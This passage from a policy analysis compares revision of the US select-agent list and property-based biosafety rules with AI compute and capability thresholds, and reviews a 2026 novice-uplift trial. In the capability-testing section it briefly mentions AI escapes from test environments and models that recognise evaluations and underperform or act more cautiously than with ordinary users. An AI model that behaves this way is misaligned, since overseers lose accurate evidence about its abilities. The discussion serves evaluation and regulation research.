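Most of this was known long before 2020, but the listing's burden on research had become harder to ignore. In response to the advance notice, 286 commenters asked CDC to remove *Brucella abortus* from the list so that scientists could develop better livestock vaccines and tests. Others wanted to study how to deliver vaccines to wild animals, which can reinfect cattle. State veterinarians and livestock groups complained that existing tests sometimes give false positives, which harm ranchers. Some commenters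 also said the rules discouraged scientists from entering the field.

The number and near-unanimity of the comments do not show that the security benefit of the listing was small. Ranchers and researchers bore the burden of the listing directly, so they had a strong reason to write in. The benefit, a slightly lower risk of attack, is spread across the whole population, and few people write to an agency to defend a benefit like that. CDC could still reasonably give weight to the commenters' experience of the rules.

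The strongest objections concerned accidents. One commenter said that *Brucella* causes more of the laboratory infections that clinical laboratories report to public health laboratories than any other agent, and that hospitals would probably stop reporting exposures once it left the list. CDC answered that the disease rarely kills or spreads and is easy to recognise and treat. That is a sound reason not to regulate *Brucella* as a potential weapon, but it doesn't address the loss of exposure reports. Doctors still have to notify health authorities of brucellosis cases, but laboratories no longer have to report exposures to the select-agent programme. If the programme's count of releases falls after 2025, the delisting may be part of the reason.

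Another commenter feared that state laboratories would stop accepting suspected samples, so hospitals that lacked proper safety cabinets would have to do the testing. CDC replied that states could still offer the testing. One of the two opponents who wrote to APHIS claimed that more than 300 veterinary workers abroad were exposed in one incident while vaccinating cattle, and that several died. APHIS replied that treatment is widely available in the United States.

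BMBL still recommends BSL-3 for laboratory work with these bacteria after delisting, because inhaling them is as dangerous to a technician as before. But as with the tuberculosis bacterium, a private company with no federal funding can now keep *Brucella* without registering or submitting a biosafety plan. The government accepted this to speed up research, and APHIS (2024) predicted that removing the barriers would "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics". It is too early to tell whether that has happened.

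### Adding an agent quickly

American law lets an agency issue a binding rule first and take public comments afterwards when a delay could endanger the public. CDC has used this procedure, called an interim final rule, for two recent additions to the select-agent list.

CDC added *Bacillus cereus* biovar *anthracis*, a soil bacterium with anthrax-like genes that scientists identified in 2010, through an interim rule published on 14 September 2016. The rule took effect 30 days later. CDC also added viruses made by inserting genes for the virulence of the original SARS virus into SARS-CoV-2, out of concern that such a hybrid, or chimera, could combine the greater deadliness of the first virus with the rapid spread of the second. That rule took effect on 17 November 2021, the day CDC published it. Laboratories had to comply from that day, although a final rule did not confirm the listing until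 March 2023.

| | *Brucella* and the other 2025 changes | *Bacillus cereus* biovar *anthracis* | SARS chimeras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Advance notice, March 2020 | Scientists identify the strain, 2010 | Scientists publish the SARS-CoV-2 genome, January 2020 |
| Time from starting point to effect | 58 months | About 6 years | About 22 months |
| Time from publishing the rule to effect | 30 days | 30 days | None |

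The starting points are not strictly comparable, because scientists needed time to learn how dangerous the *Bacillus* strain was, and nobody could have known in January 2020 which hybrids researchers might make. Still, an interim rule saves time only after officials have decided to act. It does not help them notice a hazard sooner, and nearly all of the delay for the *Bacillus* strain came before that decision.

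An agency can justify skipping public comment to deal with an urgent danger, but it would struggle to justify skipping it to remove a restriction. This makes sense for pathogens, because researchers lose time and money if *Brucella* stays on the list five years too long, while a dangerous virus left off the list for five years could kill people.

Risk groups are easier to change because the NIH Guidelines are not a regulation. A new classification in Appendix B counts as a minor action under the guidelines, so NIH does not have to seek the formal public comment required for major actions. Yet NIH took more than four years to downgrade SARS-CoV-2. A simple procedure lets officials act quickly, but only after they have gathered the evidence and decided that it is enough.

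### Revision clauses in AI laws

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted by the Act. It must do this when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example if better algorithms or more efficient chips let developers achieve more with less computation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.

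California's SB 53 leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether developers could tell before training a model that a new definition would cover them. Legislators must pass a bill to adopt a recommendation, and a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the first recommendations are due.

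New York's RAISE Act, as amended, requires an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report every year. The office could recommend a different threshold in its reports, but the threshold is set in the statute, so changing it would normally require the legislature to amend the law.

| | Who decides | Timing | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select-agent list | The two departments | Review at least every two years | Regulation, usually after public comment |
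| EU AI Act | The Commission | When necessary | Delegated act, unless Parliament or the governments object |
| SB 53 | The legislature | Recommendations every year | New statute |
| RAISE Act | The legislature | Annual reports from the oversight office | New statute |

The Commission has the quickest procedure but no fixed date for reviewing the threshold, while California has a fixed date and a slower procedure. The record of the select-agent list suggests that a law needs both a quick procedure and a fixed date. The list's two-year deadline required officials to begin a review but not to finish it, and a recommendation that legislators ignore would be no better. A stronger clause would require a decision by a set date, with published reasons, even if the decision is to change nothing.

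Changing a threshold also has much broader effects than changing a list. CDC could remove *Brucella* and keep the typhus bacterium after considering each separately. If the Commission raised the compute threshold, every model between the old and new figures would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, although some might be far more dangerous than others.

Officials may disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. As developers spend more on training, more models exceed a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it so that the rules cover only the leading ones. But more efficient training is a reason to lower it. Anyone who proposes a new figure therefore has to say whether the tier is meant to contain the most advanced models or all models that can do a certain amount of harm.

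### The difference in pace

A common measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete in about half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. The table shows how many doublings would occur during each procedure at that rate.

| Procedure | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
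|---|---|---|---|
| EU objection period, if extended | 6 | 1.5 | About 3 times |
| SB 53, from first report to new statute | 12 | 3 | 8 times |
| A select-agent review that finishes in two years | 24 | 6 | 64 times |
| The 2020 to 2025 revision | 58 | 14.5 | About 23,000 times |

On these figures, a regulator that began a similar revision when models could do one-hour tasks would finish when models could do tasks that take a person more than 11 years of full-time work. This is not a forecast, because it assumes that a recent trend will continue for almost five years, and progress was slower during the actual revision. METR, the research group that developed the measure, estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, January 2026). At that rate, task length would double about eight times in 58 months, growing roughly 300-fold.

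The comparison shows a mismatch in pace and does not measure danger. A model that can do a task twice as long is not twice as harmful, and the tasks behind the estimate are mostly in software, not in biology or weapons. A slow review also does not make the select-agent list unsafe. *Brucella* was much the same organism in 2025 as in 2020, so the relevant facts changed little while the departments carried out their review. By contrast, a revised AI threshold could be out of date before it took effect, even if officials had judged the evidence correctly at the start of the review.

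Even without the long gap between the committee's last meeting and the proposal, the process would take 20 months, long enough for task length to double five times, a 32-fold increase. An AI regulator could instead keep the slow procedure for general rules and use a much quicker one for individual models, as the Commission can when it designates a model below the threshold. The interim rules are a reasonable precedent. The regulator would act on the evidence it had, publish its reasons, and take comments while the decision was in force.

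### Evidence for moving a model down a tier

The AI laws cover how a model enters a class in much more detail than what should remove it. The *Brucella* decision rested on four kinds of evidence: how ill people became, whether treatment worked, how useful the bacteria would be to an attacker, and how burdensome the restrictions were. An AI regulator could ask similar questions, but most of the answers would be harder to get.

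Better tests might show that the original concern was wrong. Officials might place a model in a high tier because they cannot rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. If a trial large enough to detect a meaningful advantage then found that the model gave novices none, that would be good grounds for moving it down. The participants would need the best tools available. They would also need a version of the model without its refusals, so that the trial measured the model and not its safeguards.

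Improved defences could also justify a lower tier. For a model that finds software flaws, the regulator should count the fixes installed on computers in use, since a fix doesn't protect hospitals that haven't installed it.

A clean record of use is much weaker evidence about an AI model than patient outcomes are about a pathogen. Doctors know that brucellosis is usually mild because they have seen what happens to patients who catch it. If a company has run a model for a year with strict filters and nobody has misused it, the filters may be the reason. The record doesn't show that the filters can safely be removed, just as a virus's never having escaped from a BSL-4 laboratory doesn't show that the virus is harmless.

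Developers will also argue that restrictions achieve little once a competitor offers an equally capable model without them. One commenter made a related argument about *Brucella*, that attackers now had many more potent pathogens to choose from. A regulator should accept the developers' argument only when the rival model matches the dangerous ability in question and is already beyond control, for instance because its weights are public. A restriction that attackers can easily avoid is a burden with few benefits. But if every developer could move its model to a lower tier by pointing to the least restricted rival, the tier would soon be empty, although none of the models had become safer.

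Revisions should also take into account the harm that restrictions do to research. Scientists who are refused help with vaccine research suffer a real loss, as the *Brucella* researchers did. The select-agent rules for agriculture set a sensible standard, which is that the harm to research must substantially outweigh the risk. Before moving the whole model to a lower tier, though, a regulator could check whether giving verified scientists access would solve the problem.

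The evidence needed to move a model to a lower tier should depend on what that tier allows. If the tier only lets a developer drop some filters on a model that stays on its own computers, the regulator can reverse a mistake within days. The regulator could also set an expiry date on the decision, so that the developer has to repeat the tests with newer tools. If the tier lets the developer publish the weights, a mistake is permanent, so the evidence should be much stronger.

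## Regulating properties instead of named agents

A list can only name pathogens that someone has already found or made. If a researcher creates an unlisted virus, the rules for listed agents don't apply to it until an official adds it. Regulators can instead target the property that makes a pathogen dangerous, such as resistance to treatment. Such a rule covers new pathogens from the first day, but only if someone can tell which ones have the property, preferably before they cause harm.

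### Predicting danger from a genetic sequence

In 2006, the government's biosecurity advisory board suggested asking scientists whether the select-agent list could be based on organisms' predicted properties instead of their names. Software would predict from an organism's genetic sequence how dangerous it was. A National Academies committee then studied which scientific advances such a system would need, and reported in 2010 that this kind of prediction was not feasible and would not be in the foreseeable future.

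The National Academies committee ranked the predictions by difficulty. The easiest is what a single protein does, followed by what a group of proteins does together, and then how a whole organism behaves in a controlled environment. The hardest is how two or more organisms interact in nature. Infectious disease falls in this hardest category because it depends on the host's body as much as on the microbe. The committee thought that by the time biologists could predict disease from a microbe's genome, they would probably also have developed an HIV vaccine and cured the common cold. It estimated that this ability was decades away, and possibly more than a century.

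Even if biologists could predict from a genome how dangerous an organism is, select-agent status would still depend on facts that no genome contains, such as the economic damage an attack could do and what intelligence agencies know about possible attackers. A program that could recognise dangerous sequences could also help someone design them. For this reason, the committee opposed any research effort whose only purpose was to make such predictions for the select-agent rules.

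The committee's legal argument matters most for other property-based rules. People can go to prison for breaking the select-agent rules, so they need a definite answer about whether they hold a select agent. An estimate that a sequence has a 70% chance of being dangerous may be useful to a scientist, but it doesn't give them that answer. The committee therefore defended a list in which officials restrict a pathogen after experience has shown that it is dangerous. It accepted that this would miss a newly designed weapon, but thought a new agent was far more likely to emerge in nature or by accident in legitimate research.

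That forecast is now 16 years old, and some of the biology has advanced faster than the committee expected. The retrained version of the genome model Evo 2 is progress, but its predictions about SARS-CoV-2 concern small changes to one of the most studied viruses. They don't show that software can judge an unfamiliar genome with the certainty that a criminal law requires.

### The yellow-flag proposal

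The committee thought that software could classify sequences, which is easier than predicting what they do because it only requires comparing a new sequence with known ones. The software would check how much of a select agent's genome was present and how closely each part matched. The committee recommended that the government define how much of the genome, and how close a match, would count as each agent on the list, so that a company that makes DNA to order could tell whether a customer had requested one.

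The committee outlined a "yellow flag" system for sequences that fall outside those boundaries but could still contribute to a weapon. Scientists would deposit suspicious sequences in a central database, and other researchers would add evidence about what each one does. Expert groups would review the evidence and decide whether to keep the flag, remove it, or consider the sequence for the select-agent list. If a customer ordered a flagged sequence, the DNA company would contact the customer to check that the order was legitimate and that the customer knew about the danger.

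A flag would not restrict access to a sequence, so reviewers could act on weaker evidence and change their minds quickly. The drawback is that a company could still fill a suspicious order. The committee suggested some more formal uses, such as a central system for reporting orders, which could reveal a customer who had split orders for a virus's genome between two companies. It offered the scheme for consideration but did not recommend it, partly because it had not examined the costs.

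### Restricted experiments

The select-agent regulations already contain a small property-based rule. A laboratory needs specific government approval before it carries out a "restricted experiment". Smith, Gangadharan and colleagues, in *Review of Restricted Experiment Requests, Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, describe three kinds:

- giving a select agent resistance to a drug, if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control
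- making DNA that contains the genes for an especially potent listed toxin
- making the SARS chimeras that CDC listed in 2021

The CDC examines the planned experiment, the laboratory's precautions and whether other drugs would still work against the agent. A committee of government scientists advises on requests that raise new questions. An approval covers one institution and one lead researcher, who cannot transfer it to a colleague elsewhere.

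The table compares the requests CDC reviewed in two periods. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, reports the earlier figures.

| | 2006–2013 | 2014–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 618 | 113 |
| Requests that met the definition | 91 | 20 |
| Approved | 31 | 12 |
| Denied | 60 | 8 |

In both periods, every denied request involved drug resistance. For the eight most recent denials, CDC concluded that the knowledge gained would not justify the risk to the public even under the strictest precautions. Eleven of the 12 approvals concerned genes for botulinum toxin, and the other concerned monkeypox samples that resisted an antiviral drug. Nine institutions made the 20 requests, while an average of 276 were registered with CDC each year. The rule therefore affects few laboratories, but it can stop an experiment, which a biosafety level does not do.

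Scientists are unsure what even this narrow definition covers. Of the 113 requests, 93 did not need approval. Two related species of bacteria accounted for 51 requests, and 49 of those were outside the definition. CDC encourages laboratories to ask when in doubt, and answering a few unnecessary questions a year takes little work.

Smith and colleagues, who work for the CDC division that decides these requests, suggest that the number fell because researchers now understand the rule better. That is plausible, but some scientists may have stopped proposing such work. CDC referred no violations for investigation between 2014 and 2021, compared with four between 2003 and 2013.

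The rule's main limit is that it still depends on the list. It does not apply to a laboratory that makes an unlisted bacterium resistant to treatment, although the NIH Guidelines have a similar restriction for institutions that take NIH money. The rule also covers only a few properties, and apart from the SARS chimeras, none of its three categories covers making a listed virus spread more easily.

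### Canada's rule on enhanced pathogens

Canada's licensing system covers newly engineered pathogens because it defines pathogens broadly. The *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009), as amended in March 2026, defines "human pathogen" to include any microbe in risk groups 2 to 4, even if the official registry does not list it, and any synthetic version.

A further duty applies before the work begins. Section 5 of the Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015) covers anyone who works under a licence and intends to increase:

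- a pathogen's virulence or ability to cause disease
- its ability to spread
- its resistance to prevention or treatment
- the toxicity of a toxin

That person must notify the licence holder and the institution's biological safety officer in writing. The duty depends on the intended change, so it applies whether or not the result would be on any list.

But section 5 only requires notice. It bans nothing, and the researcher does not have to tell the health minister or wait for permission. The government has more control through the licence. Before licensing scientific research, the minister must find that the applicant has a plan for managing biosafety and biosecurity risks. A licence for risk group 4 lasts at most one year, compared with five for group 2, so officials review the most dangerous work more often.

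Notifying the safety officer takes little effort, and it involves someone who knows the laboratory while the experiment can still change. But the officer may find it hard to object to a senior scientist's project. A duty based on intention also misses accidents, since a researcher who unexpectedly makes a pathogen more dangerous had nothing to report beforehand. Under a separate Canadian rule, anyone who discovers that they hold a pathogen their licence does not cover must tell the safety officer without delay, store it properly, and dispose of it or transfer it to an authorised facility within 30 days. This gives the researcher a lawful way to correct the mistake, and so less reason to hide it.

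The 2026 amendments kept this approach and made the registry easier for the minister to update. They also lowered the threshold for reporting incidents, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026).

### From lists to consequences in American policy

American policy on high-risk research has also moved toward regulating properties, mostly through conditions on federal funding. The government's 2012 policy on dual-use research (legitimate research that someone could misuse) covered only projects that involved both one of 15 listed agents and toxins and one of seven listed kinds of experimental result. The May 2024 policy covered far more agents, including every select agent, and added a category for pathogens with pandemic potential, defined by what they could do.

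Executive Order 14292 halted that policy in May 2025 and also suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function, in which scientists make an organism more harmful. The replacement, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. It describes the change as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach" (United States Government, 2026).

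Under the new policy, research is dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

- making an agent's effects more harmful
- disrupting immunity or making a vaccine less effective
- making an agent resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection
- making it more stable or better able to spread
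- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses in agricultural trade. This second condition narrows the policy's scope the most, because the policy's definition of a biological agent includes almost any microbe that can harm a living thing, and scientists often change which hosts a virus infects for ordinary reasons.

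Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. They may fund "potential" cases, which could become the prohibited kind, if reviewers are satisfied that they will not. The definition covers only outcomes that experts expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

The review has five main steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and confirms the answer in writing.
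2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution compare the risks and benefits before applying for money.
3. If an agency is considering the project, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function.
4. A single federal review body makes a recommendation to the agency, within 90 days if practicable.
5. Once the project has funding, the institution checks it at least once a year. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

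Each year, the review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations from researchers who say the policy does not cover their work. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and up to five years of federal funding for the life sciences.

Under the restricted-experiment rule, CDC can approve a hazardous project if the precautions are good enough. The 2026 policy instead requires the researcher to change the experiment so that it avoids the prohibited outcome, even if the work would be done at BSL-4.

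None of this has been tried yet. Agencies have until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until January 2027 to finish adding the policy to their grant terms. The suspension in the executive order continues until the agencies issue their guidance and the reviews can begin.

### Privately funded and computational research

The policy has a much broader definition of dangerous research than its predecessors, but its power still comes mainly from federal money.

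| Type of research | What the 2026 policy does |
|---|---|
| Federally funded | Bans dangerous gain-of-function and requires review of potential cases |
| Privately funded, at an institution that receives federal life-science funds | Requires the institution to look for such projects and report them every year, and encourages it to prevent dangerous ones |
| At an institution with no federal funds | Strongly encourages similar oversight, and warns that failure may affect future funding |
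| Purely computational | Does not ban it, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern |

A university could therefore have to report a privately funded project that the government would refuse to fund, even though the policy does not clearly forbid the work. A company that never intends to seek federal money has even less reason to comply. The United States Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would need new legislation, and says a working group will look at options. The gap for private laboratories working with unlisted pathogens will remain until Congress acts.

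The exception for computational research covers software that designs new biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent in a laboratory. This boundary is reasonable because a design on a screen can't infect anyone, and a broader rule would cover much harmless software. But others can use the design, including companies to which the policy barely applies. The White House science office must convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap, but for now the policy gives that group no rules to enforce.

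### Arguments over the 2026 policy

The best argument for the policy is that a list can direct attention to the wrong research. A scientist could avoid review by working on an unlisted relative of a listed virus, even if the result would be just as dangerous. A rule about outcomes covers that work without waiting years for officials to revise the list. It also requires researchers, who are usually the first to notice an unexpected result, to keep reassessing their own projects. The argument for the ban is that no laboratory is perfectly secure, so it may be better not to do a few experiments at all if an accident could start a pandemic.

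The main objection is that nobody can be sure where the boundary lies. Bloomfield and colleagues criticised earlier policies for the vague phrase "reasonably anticipated", and "substantial risk" and "non-trivial likelihood" are also vague. An institution that could lose five years of funding may block harmless projects to be safe. The penalties can even apply to a researcher who fails to recognise and report an unanticipated result. The policy could hinder useful work on vaccines, although it does not prohibit developing essential medical products. A ban on federal funding could also push some research into private laboratories, where the government has less oversight.

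The 2010 committee's reasoning supports this objection. It thought that uncertain predictions belonged in a flexible warning system, whereas the 2026 policy attaches severe penalties to them. The committee, however, was considering predictions from a genetic sequence alone. Reviewers of a grant proposal also know the original organism, the methods and the scientist's goal, so their task is easier, though they will still disagree about borderline cases. The review body has to report publicly on its recommendations every year, and if those reports explain the reasons, researchers will gradually learn what the definitions mean in practice.

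### Capability thresholds as property-based rules

Capability thresholds, such as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, apply the same idea to AI. They can cover a small model with a dangerous ability, which a compute threshold would miss, but someone has to show that the model has the ability.

AI developers can test for dangerous properties much more easily than biologists can. The 2010 committee concluded that only actual experience reliably shows how dangerous a pathogen is. Nobody can ethically infect volunteers with a new and possibly lethal virus, and results from animals may not apply to people. A developer can run a model on thousands of tasks before releasing it, then repeat the tests with different instructions and tools. It can also test the model during training and stop if a dangerous ability appears. These tests carry some risk, as the escapes from test environments in 2026 showed, but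 they can produce a lot of evidence before the public has access.

Tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, because a model may fail a task it can do if testers give it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts. A developer can reduce this problem by spending more on testing, but it can't try everything that millions of users might try. A pass on a safety test should therefore count for less if the testers had little time or limited access to the model.

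A model may also behave differently during testing. A virus can't recognise an animal experiment, but language models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and some have written in their reasoning that they suspected they were in one. Such a model could perform below its real ability, or act more cautiously than it would with an ordinary user. Training may have rewarded different behaviour in situations that look like tests, so this doesn't require anything like human motives.

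The AI equivalent of an unannounced inspection is a test that resembles ordinary use as closely as possible. Testers can also train a copy of the model further on the task to see whether an ability that seemed missing quickly appears. Both methods make a false result less likely, but neither can prove that the model has no undetected abilities.

### The 2026 trial of novices

To measure a model's uplift directly, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest public trial of this kind, which is the trial of novices that Marshall and colleagues describe.

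The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks in a laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that modelled virus production. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

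| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Nine successes are too few to settle whether the models helped, though the first row seems to show that they did not. The results are compatible with the AI group's true success rate being anywhere from about a quarter of the other group's to 2.6 times as high. Only the last of the three differences in the table was statistically significant, and that comparison leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

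The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, and on that assumption they needed about 75 people in each group. If the models had actually doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial on the same statistical basis would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations could supervise 700 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks.

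Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and people who get further in eight weeks might succeed if they had longer. But the researchers chose the combined analysis after they saw how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

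The trial also shows that a developer relying only on written tests could overestimate how much its model helps a beginner. Leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, yet the novices often struggled to get accurate answers to the questions that mattered. An expert might have noticed the models' mistakes and asked a better question. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a manual technique that is hard to describe.

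A real attacker might do better or worse than the trial's participants. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined person might learn to use the models much better. But the participants did not have to equip a laboratory, acquire materials or combine the tasks into one complete project, all of which would be difficult for an attacker.

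The models are also now out of date, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Deciding when the evidence is unclear

Suppose a law put a model in a high tier if it made novices at least twice as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. The trial's best estimate, 1.4, is below that threshold, but the top of its range, 2.62, is above it. The classification would then depend on who had the burden of proof. The mid-2025 models would probably go into the high tier if developers had to show that their models were below the threshold, and would stay out if the regulator had to show that they were above it.

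Biosafety usually puts this burden on the person who wants to do the work. That is reasonable when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, but it is harder to justify if the high tier keeps a useful model from everyone while researchers spend a year on another trial.

A ratio is also an incomplete measure of danger. Doubling a success rate from one in a million to two in a million matters much less than doubling it from 10% to 20%, and either increase matters more if many people are likely to try. A threshold would need to specify the task, the kind of user and the starting success rate, or two competent testers could classify the same model differently.

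The yellow-flag proposal suggests a way to use weak evidence without treating it as strong. A high score on a quick written test could trigger more thorough testing and temporary precautions, such as tighter filters, without a finding of wrongdoing by the developer. Penalties would apply to developers who skipped the tests, hid the results or ignored the precautions, all of which a regulator can prove more easily than exactly how much a model helps a novice.
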